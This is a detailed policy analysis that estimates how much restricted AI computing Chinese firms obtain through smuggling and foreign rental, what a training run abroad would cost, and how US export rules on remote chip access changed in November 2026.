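Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that left the legal supply chain or went missing, according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected,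 and gets a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000.

ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips was lower, at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the gap comes from Epoch AI's assumption that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The two estimates differ by only about 23% in the number of chips, but by 47% in H100-equivalents. Reports of rentals are ambiguous for the same reason, since a lease of "10,000 Nvidia chips" could mean 10,000 H100-equivalents or 25,000.

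Chinese firms probably got more computing power from renting abroad than from smuggling, but the ranges overlap so much (600,000 to 1.8 million for rental, 290,000 to 1.6 million for smuggling) that smuggling could easily have been the larger source. The Institute for Progress estimates that the two were nearly equal.

Epoch AI leaves out cloud computing outside China, so in principle one can add the two figures, but it is sometimes unclear which figure should include certain chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 belong in the smuggling estimate if they went to China, or in the rental estimate if they are in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit and Chinese customers use them remotely.

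*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This figure measures the chips by the electricity they draw, so comparing it with Epoch AI's requires assumptions about each chip's power use. Assuming an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and a B200 needs 2, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and about 1.9 million if all were B200s. Both are well above Epoch AI's median, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure also covers most of another year, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

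### Megawatts in South-East Asia

Garcia Herrero, an economist, instead estimates how much of the data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a link to China. The base case, which counts known owners and tenants, is 32% of live capacity. The upper bound is 63%, assuming every unknown tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the linked share is above 45%. Garcia Herrero says there is no public data on how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies.

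The article contains two unrelated 32% figures. Garcia Herrero's is a share of four countries' data centres in 2026, and the Institute for Progress's is a share of China's computing power in 2027.

The range from 32% to 63% is wide because Garcia Herrero could not identify the tenants of roughly a third of the capacity. About 84% of the region's data-centre capacity is colocation, where even the landlord may not know who uses the servers.

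Capacity linked to China also includes more than what Chinese AI developers rent. A building with a Chinese owner counts even if an American cloud company has leased it. Two operators with Chinese links, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and their ties to China run mainly through ByteDance. Chinese ownership and tenancy therefore often go together, but ownership alone doesn't show who rents the capacity.

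Megawatts also do not convert reliably into chips. Structure Research, a firm that studies data centres, found that contracted capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Wallstreetcn. If that capacity were filled entirely with B200s, at the 2 kilowatts each assumed above, it would hold about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what Chinese companies are thought to rent worldwide. But customers sign contracts long before a building is ready, some halls will hold ordinary servers, and many tenants are not Chinese.

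Garcia Herrero also reports that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in South-East Asia, so even a perfect count of the region would miss about a third of the total. Two-thirds of a million H100-equivalents is about 670,000, which happens to equal King's lower bound for the world.

### How much of it is for training?

None of these figures is an estimate of offshore training. They measure all the chips that Chinese companies can use, for whatever purpose.

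A million H100-equivalents running 80% of the time would supply about 7 billion hours a year, more than 20 times the 298 million H100-hours that Corvino estimated China's AI developers use annually for training. His estimate may well be too low, because he based it on the training run of DeepSeek V3, a model known for needing little computing. But even if the true amount were five times higher, training would occupy less than a quarter of the rented chips. Either most of the rented computing is used for something else, or much of it sits idle, or the figure of one million is too high.

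Zakaria wrote that Chinese developers probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of communication delays. A reader commented below the article that the distance between China and the data centre should not be a barrier, which seems right. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other, so it matters little if progress reports take an extra fraction of a second to reach an engineer in Beijing. Delays do make it difficult to combine clusters in different countries into one training run, but they don't prevent a run inside a single large cluster, which is what the reports from Malaysia and Singapore describe.

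Researchers could also disagree about which company some chips should count toward. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses this for OpenAI, whose models Microsoft also runs on its own machines for its own customers. On a high estimate, the computing power Microsoft uses for this equals about a quarter of OpenAI's own. Similarly, if a cloud company in Singapore runs Alibaba's Qwen for customers in Indonesia, a researcher could reasonably count the chips as Alibaba's or leave them out.

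Comparisons between China and the United States also depend on whether rented chips are included. King counts only chips that Chinese companies own, and projects that China will have less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. The Institute for Progress puts it at about sixteen to one for training alone.

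### What is reasonably certain

Chinese companies very probably have access to several hundred thousand H100-equivalents abroad. This estimate rests on many separate reports of leases, most of which would have to be wrong or badly exaggerated for the total to be lower. Some reports concern clusters that were still under construction, so the amount in use at any particular time may have been smaller. A total as high as 9 million is not plausible.

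One million is a sensible central figure, but the agreement between researchers is weaker evidence for it than it seems. King and Zakaria relied on much of the same journalism and the same Epoch AI sales data, and the Institute for Progress probably did too. If reporters have missed a large group of customers, for example at American clouds or small neoclouds, all three estimates will be too low.

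Whether a developer can train a frontier model abroad depends less on the total computing power rented than on the size of the largest single cluster. The cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

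## What does a training run abroad require and cost?

Distance adds little to the difficulty or cost of training a model. A developer can send the data to another continent in days and copy the finished model back in hours. The harder parts are finding enough linked chips, committing to pay for them and keeping access until the run ends. Those problems are manageable for a run of 10^25 FLOP but serious for one of 10^26.

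### Chips and days

The size of a training run follows from a simple formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The European Commission (2025) calls this the hardware-based approach in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% of that peak, each chip does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,250 H100s, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500.

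The 40% is the least certain number in the formula. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, calls that share typical for a cluster of 2,048 H100s training a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming higher, but adds that the share tends to fall as models grow because the chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for each other. So 40% is probably optimistic for 32,500 chips.

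Newer chips have higher theoretical speeds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second for its version of the B300, so at 40% of that peak a developer would need 1,430 of them for 10^25 FLOP and 14,300 for 10^26. But Beam's developers achieved 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart. At 21%, a developer would need about 2,720 and 27,200 chips, not far below the numbers for the H100.

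Developers can check the result with a second formula, which multiplies the number of parameters active at any moment by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data and by six. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 10^25 run from a 10^26 run, but not to settle a case close to a legal threshold.

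A developer with fewer chips can run them for longer, but only up to a point. The 2,048 H100s in the *Dion3* example would take 143 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost four years to reach 10^26, by which time the model would be out of date.

### The rent

Prices for the same chip vary considerably between sources. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for the B300 in late November. The table uses $2.74 and $10.85 for a 90-day run.

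| Chip and share of peak speed | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Rent | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% | 3,250 | $19 million | 32,500 | $192 million |
| B300 at 40% | 1,430 | $33 million | 14,300 | $335 million |
| B300 at 21% | 2,720 | $64 million | 27,200 | $638 million |

The H100 figures may be too low for someone looking for a large cluster now. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, puts its market rate at $6.53 an hour per chip. At that price the larger run would cost about $460 million. Parekh also reports that SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, is offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. That cluster could finish a 10^26 run in about two months, for $350 million.

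These figures cover only the final run. Developers also try ideas that they later abandon, and the Joint Research Centre notes that these experiments use significant computing power. A developer could run some of these experiments on a smaller cluster in its home country.

Rents were volatile in 2026. TMTPost reports in *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* that spot rents for Nvidia's B200 were 28% higher in November than six months earlier. It cites data showing smaller rises for longer contracts, at 22% for 12 months and 14% for 24 months. Some rents then fell in the autumn, and Parekh puts the B300's rent 24% below its mid-October level. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output fell sharply over the year while rents rose, which makes it harder to pay for a large training run out of sales.

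Alder, the invented developer from Norland, would pay roughly the same rent for the same chips in Sudland as at home. A Chinese company may even save money by going abroad. If it had to pay the premium at home that Bloomberg estimated for the servers in Qingyang, about 350% above the American rate, the $335 million run would cost around $1.5 billion.

### Sending the data out and the model back

The four engineers carried 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia in 2025. Sending that much takes about 7.4 days at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second. The engineers reportedly expected an online transfer to take months. A two-month transfer would average only about 120 megabits per second, so the problem was probably a slow or congested link out of China rather than the distance. If the trip took a day from door to door, carrying the data in suitcases was about as fast as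 sending it over a 7-gigabit-per-second connection.

A larger training run doesn't necessarily need much more data. A model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, would have to process about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. At four bytes per token, that is around 210 terabytes, which would take about two days to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. A model with ten times as many active parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP on the same text. Images and video take up far more space, but a developer that collects its data from the public web can download much of it directly to the host country.

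Sending the trained model home takes less time than the outbound transfer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, its weights would take about six hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and under 40 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Location also affects connection quality. Asia Times reports that American security concerns led companies to reroute planned undersea cables from Hong Kong to places such as Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines. Partly for this reason, customers in the region increasingly put their computers in Singapore, Johor or Thailand.

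Distance barely slows the run itself, because the chips exchange data mainly with each other. Light in a fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back, but little besides commands and progress reports has to travel that far.

Serving users from abroad depends more on the international link than training does, because each request has to travel to the model and each answer back. The extra delay is barely noticeable in a single chat reply, but it adds up when a program calls the model hundreds of times in a row. A fault in the link interrupts the service immediately, whereas a training run can continue for a few hours without its engineers. Serving also constantly sends users' private data across the border.

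### Finding a cluster and signing for it

The chips have to be close together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a job on a 512-chip cluster can run two to three times slower if the operator assigns it servers at random, because the traffic between them clogs the network. A developer therefore can't assemble 32,500 chips from a dozen providers' spare capacity. It needs a provider that has built a cluster of that size and can rent out most of it at once.

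In the spring of 2026 even small clusters were scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting one to buying drugs. By late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, but large buyers may not have benefited much. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote that rentals of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk is a seller with an interest in denying a glut, but his claim makes sense because many more companies can supply 3,000 chips than 30,000. A 10^25 FLOP run could be done on fewer than 5,000 of either chip. A 10^26 FLOP run on 5,000 B300s would take more than eight months even at 40% utilization.

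Most large contracts also last far longer than 90 days. Rental terms range from an hour to five years, but providers have usually borrowed to buy the chips, and lenders increasingly want customers to guarantee a minimum payment or to pay whether or not they use the chips, according to Clifford Chance's *data centres and ai compute infrastructure insights 2026* (2026). It reports that chip leases in this market have typically run for 24 to 36 months. On a two-year commitment, the 32,500 H100s would cost about $1.6 billion instead of $192 million. A frontier developer can use the other 21 months for its next model or for serving users, but if it overestimates its needs, it has to pay for chips it doesn't use. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload capacity they had overcommitted to.

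A small developer can find 3,000 chips for a few months, but a young company may have to pay much of the rent in advance because lenders look at the customer's credit as well as the contract. Signing for longer doesn't reliably bring a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some customers were paying more than the current hourly price to secure future capacity.

### Working on another company's machines

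The provider is mainly responsible for supplying power. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the smaller run draws about 4.6 megawatts and the larger one about 46. Many data centres can supply the smaller run, but the larger one needs a large site with an existing grid connection, although it would use only about 2% of the capacity customers have contracted in Johor.

The provider's technicians also replace failed parts, so the customer may need nobody on site, or just a few engineers to load data and set up the software. Asia Times mentions a second option, in which Chinese firms install their own server cabinets abroad. These firms need more staff there and an American licence for restricted chips.

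Security matters more to a frontier developer. Whoever runs the building has physical access to the machines, and the host government has authority over the provider. Encryption protects stored files well, but the chips ordinarily have to work on unencrypted data. A thief who copied the weights, which take up a few terabytes, would get something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. For a company such as Moonshot, which publishes its weights, that danger largely ends with the release, although its training data and methods stay secret. A developer that sells access to a closed model has far more to lose, and its home government might too.

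Domestic rules on exporting data, such as China's on private data, depend more on the type of data than on the developer's size. Public web text usually faces few restrictions.

### Losing access before the run ends

The greatest practical risk for Chinese companies in late 2026 is that their provider stops serving them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Less than three weeks later, after the new American rule, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. A neocloud that depends on new chips therefore has good reason to drop a Chinese customer even when the law would let it continue.

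The head of one neocloud told TechCrunch that companies serving finished models had cut ties with Chinese customers, according to a Ukrainian version of the article on InternetUA (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (roughly, "The AI bubble is holding firm"). The executive guessed that about a gigawatt of computing might return to the market. Rents hardly moved, so other customers seem to be renting the chips.

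A contract may offer little protection. Either side can end SpaceX's leases with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh, which would be just long enough to finish the runs worked out above if the notice came on the first day. A developer that loses its cluster halfway through a run could resume elsewhere without losing its progress, because training software regularly saves the state of the run. For a model the size of K3, each saved copy might take up about 40 terabytes, since it includes working data as well as the weights. Sending one home at 10 gigabits per second would take about nine hours. A small developer has a fair chance of finding another 3,000 chips within weeks, but a frontier developer may find no other willing provider with a large enough cluster free.

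Alder is less likely to lose its cluster this way. Sudland's cloud companies depend on the United States for chips, but they probably don't depend on Norland for anything comparable.

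## How did American law treat remote use of chips before and after November 2026?

Until November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent American chips to a Chinese company without a licence from the US government, because American export law applied when chips moved and a rental moves only data. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires a licence to switch chips already abroad to such rentals.

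### Why renting was lawful

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the basis for most American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Act authorises the president to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", which are commodities, software and technology, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The president has delegated that power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which uses it through the Export Administration Regulations. A Chinese company that logs in to a server in Johor receives none of these items, because the chips stay in the building and the company gets back its own data in processed form.

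In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether its export regulations applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that they do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also did not regard the provider as the exporter when a customer takes away the results of its computations. By that reasoning, a Malaysian data centre exports nothing when a Chinese customer copies home a model it trained there.

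The opinion left some limits in place. A provider that sends controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the system, to a foreign customer is still exporting them. Americans also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could break the rule without being certain that its service would assist such work.

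BIS already thought in 2009 that it could restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the export of the machine, which is relevant to what it did in 2026. Exporters could ship some computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them in person or over a network. BIS wrote in the opinion that this condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a service outside the regulations, but it made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

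Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) confirmed that the same reasoning covered software that customers use online without downloading it. The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. The opinion concerned encryption software on a server in the United States, and the bureau saw no need for a licence even if foreign governments used it.

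In each opinion, BIS answered one inquirer's question on the facts supplied, and in the 2009 letter it warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that wrote in 2008 had described customers who ran predetermined programs on a shifting pool of machines. A five-year lease of a whole cluster to a company training a frontier model is quite different. But BIS did not withdraw the opinions, and Freshfields connects the growth of chip rental in South-East Asia and the Middle East to the absence of a general control on remote access.

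### Tighter rules on buyers and military uses

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023. It also applies to companies headquartered or owned in Macau or any other country in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in the group, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia and Nicaragua.

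Renting from a non-Chinese owner remained possible, so the 2023 rule probably made it more attractive.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed training for the first time, though narrowly. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that a licence might be needed when someone knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This could apply to an exporter who supplies chips to a cloud provider that will train such a model for a Chinese company, a provider that switches chips it already has to this purpose, or an American who helps with the work. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist, even if they had broken no rule.

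A provider that knowingly trained a model for a Chinese weapons institute was therefore taking a serious legal risk, but one that rented chips to Alibaba for Qwen probably was not, unless it knew of a military purpose. A test based on purpose is hard to apply because the same model can write advertisements and analyse satellite photographs, and the provider rarely knows who will use it. The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty because it is based on the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power.

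The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also moved part of the 2023 requirement to a new section of the regulations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. After the announcement, some exporters wondered whether they still needed a licence to ship chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

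The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said the licence requirement had applied all along. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips went to such subsidiaries in the meantime.

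The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, though BIS did not define the phrase, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, this permission extends to data centres that may have received their chips without a valid licence. BIS did, however, refer exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* interprets this as a possible sign that BIS expected exporters to review old sales.

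The guidance did not affect Chinese companies renting from non-Chinese owners, so the leases in Singapore and Malaysia that the Financial Times had described could continue.

### The remote access rule, step by step

The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is an "interim final" rule, so it took effect at once and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what is usually called AI, because of an executive order on terminology. The term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than today's.

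The central provision is section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is an end-use control, which means it requires a licence because of what somebody will do with an item. It covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to restricted customers. As in 2009, being aware of a high probability that this will happen counts as knowing, and BIS does not allow companies to deliberately avoid learning the facts. Exporters and data centres must therefore investigate who owns and controls their customers.

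The new provision does not allow the exemption that American export law usually gives foreign-made products when controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" rule because an American chip remains controlled even after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

Restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere, although Johnson describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance is a restricted customer at a data centre in Johor, and would also be one at a data centre in Frankfurt. The rule covers indirect access too, so a Chinese customer's access through a reseller still requires a licence.

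Unless Norland is under an American arms embargo, Alder, the invented developer from Norland, is not a restricted customer. It could then rent any number of chips in Sudland without coming under section 744.24, even if that broke Norland's law.

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12 million TPP in total. The word "total" is somewhat ambiguous. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster uses the plural, which suggests that the limit applies to all the restricted customers at a site combined. If so, ten Chinese customers who each rent a hundred H100s could put a data centre over the limit.

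The rule counts data centres as one if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the limit simply by dividing a cluster between two buildings. The definition could cover much more than divided training clusters, because large cloud companies routinely connect their sites for reliability. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and names how BIS would combine sites as a key subject for comments.

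If a data centre buys chips for local customers and starts renting them to a Chinese company a year later, the rule treats the change as a new transfer. The owner, operator or other party making the change needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, the need for a licence would depend only on what the exporter knew on the day of shipment, however the chips were used later.

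No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that selects videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is potentially valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses rely on recommendations. But a customer can use the same chip to rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so a provider that relies on the exception needs some way of knowing what its customer is running.

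Data centres that provided more than the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Under the rule, those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Qualifying shipments that were already on their way have a 30-day allowance.

BIS will consider applications under section 744.24 case by case, so a data centre with a Chinese customer could in principle get a licence.

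The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will go elsewhere. The commerce secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

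The country licence and section 744.24 are separate requirements, but both can apply to the same company. A Malaysian cloud company needs the country licence even for chips that will serve only Malaysian hospitals, while Microsoft can equip a data centre nearby without one. Section 744.24 applies to either company if it rents more than the limit to Alibaba. Only section 744.24 can apply to a data centre in Frankfurt.

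The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to show that a foreign factory may make advanced chips for them without a licence. That part concerns how Chinese companies obtain their own chips and does not cover renting.

### What the limit allows

The limit equals some 758 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Over 90 days at 40% of peak speed, the number of chips times the output of each gives:

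758 × 3.1 × 10^21 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under a quarter of a 10^25 FLOP run and about 2% of a 10^26 run. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, renting for 90 days would cost about $4.5 million.

A customer willing to wait about 386 days could complete 10^25 FLOP on the same 758 chips, but 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore still use a single foreign data centre without a licence to run experiments, refine an existing model or train a smaller one, but it can't train a frontier model there in any useful time.

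A customer needs fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, about 300 B200s reach it, which is slightly more than four of the 72-chip cabinets in ByteDance's Malaysian plan. The whole plan, at about 90,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly 120 times the limit.

The Malaysian job of 2025, which used about 2,400 chips, is a closer case. If the chips were H100s, they totaled three times the current limit. If they were older A100s, which count for about 5,000 TPP each, they came almost exactly to the limit.

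The limit is calculated the same way whether the customer trains a model or runs one, and BIS says it intends to cover both. Moonshot reportedly sought clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe. If those chips were H100s, a data centre there that accepted the request would exceed the limit more than ten times over, even if Moonshot never trained anything on them.

### A licence for the chip, not the rental

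Section 744.24 requires a licence to send chips to a data centre, or to change what they are for, when the chips are to be rented out. It does not classify the rental itself as an export. BIS took the same approach to some computers in 2009, on a much smaller scale.

The roundabout method matters because the 2018 Act in its present form covers items but has no equivalent provision for services such as cloud computing. According to another rule of the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Act lets the agency regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, and restrict them for end uses that it considers a threat to national security. A rule that simply banned renting to Chinese companies would have had a doubtful basis and contradicted the agency's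 own opinions.

The legal basis seems firm for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border and BIS has long made export licences depend on how an item will be used at its destination. Later changes of use are more open to challenge. If a Malaysian company stops renting its servers to a bank and starts renting them to Alibaba, the chips do not move or change owner. BIS can still call this a transfer, because it stated in May 2025 that the term includes a change in end use or end user within one country. The company could reply that BIS is in fact regulating a service.

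Services that were already running are the hardest to fit into the scheme. If Alibaba rented the cluster before the rule appeared and still rents it, the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. This may explain why such data centres risk restrictions on future exports under the rule. BIS can deny a company more chips without first proving that its existing business is a violation.

Licensing the chip also limits what the rule can reach. BIS has nothing to license in a data centre that uses only Chinese-made chips containing no American technology. Data centres inside the United States also appear to be outside section 744.24. BIS describes the section as a control on chips going to overseas data centres, and a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has not been exported. The 2009 and 2014 opinions would still apply to a Chinese customer who rents that chip.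 Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for cloud services but doesn't entirely overturn it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access as well as exports and transfers. An earlier version stalled in the Senate after its introduction in September 2024. The House passed the current bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

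The bill has sponsors from both parties. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can use the cloud to access technology they are barred from importing. Democratic Senator Ron Wyden made the same point in a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) about using servers over the internet to get around export bans.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the bill as necessary to secure BIS's authority over cloud computing. The brief predates the November rule, which shows that BIS believes it can do a good deal without the bill. But a company challenging the rule in court could cite the House's vote to add remote use to the 2018 Act as evidence that the Act did not already cover it. That argument is not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes clarify powers that an agency already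 has, and the rule claims a power over transfers that is different from the one in the bill.

The House and Senate texts differ considerably. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as any foreign person's use, over any network, of any item subject to the 2018 Act, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) narrows almost every part of that definition. It also requires that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, a harder standard to meet than "could pose." Its examples include training a model that makes it much easier to produce biological weapons, or one that evades human control by deception.

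| | Remote access rule | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS controls | Supply of chips and changes in their use | Remote access | Provision of remote access |
| Whose use | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Which items | Advanced chips and related items | Anything subject to the 2018 Act | Items on the Commerce Control List |
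| Which services | Direct or indirect access to computing power | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Minimum volume | More than 12 million TPP | None | None |
| Expiry | None | None | 10 years after enactment |

Neither bill would itself prohibit any rental. BIS would still have to specify by regulation which items, customers and volumes need a licence. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could then take action against companies outside the United States as well as American ones.

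IAPS considers the Senate text too narrow because it covers only IaaS. A Chinese developer could instead train a model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software as well as the chips, and the Senate text would not let BIS regulate this. IAPS recommends adding such platforms. The November rule depends less on the type of service because it refers to access to computing power in general.

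The definition in the House text, by contrast, seems too broad. It appears to cover finished software that people use online, which would let BIS control who may use an American AI model as well as who may rent a chip. The commerce secretary had already told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models, although IAPS considers it unclear whether the letter covered remote use or only the transfer of the weights. IAPS thinks Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may do in such cases.

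The Remote Access Security Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. At the end of June, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the House text to a larger bill. On 30 July, Freshfields described the Senate version as awaiting a vote and gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. But *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, named three other chip bills, and not this one, as likely additions to the Senate's defence bill. According to Johnson, BIS relied on the 2018 Act when it issued its rule in November.

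### The dispute over past deals

The rule applies from 19 November 2026, but BIS also used it to comment on earlier deals. Morrison Foerster objects to what it calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. If those deals were illegal at the time, data centres and their suppliers could face penalties whatever they do before February 2027.

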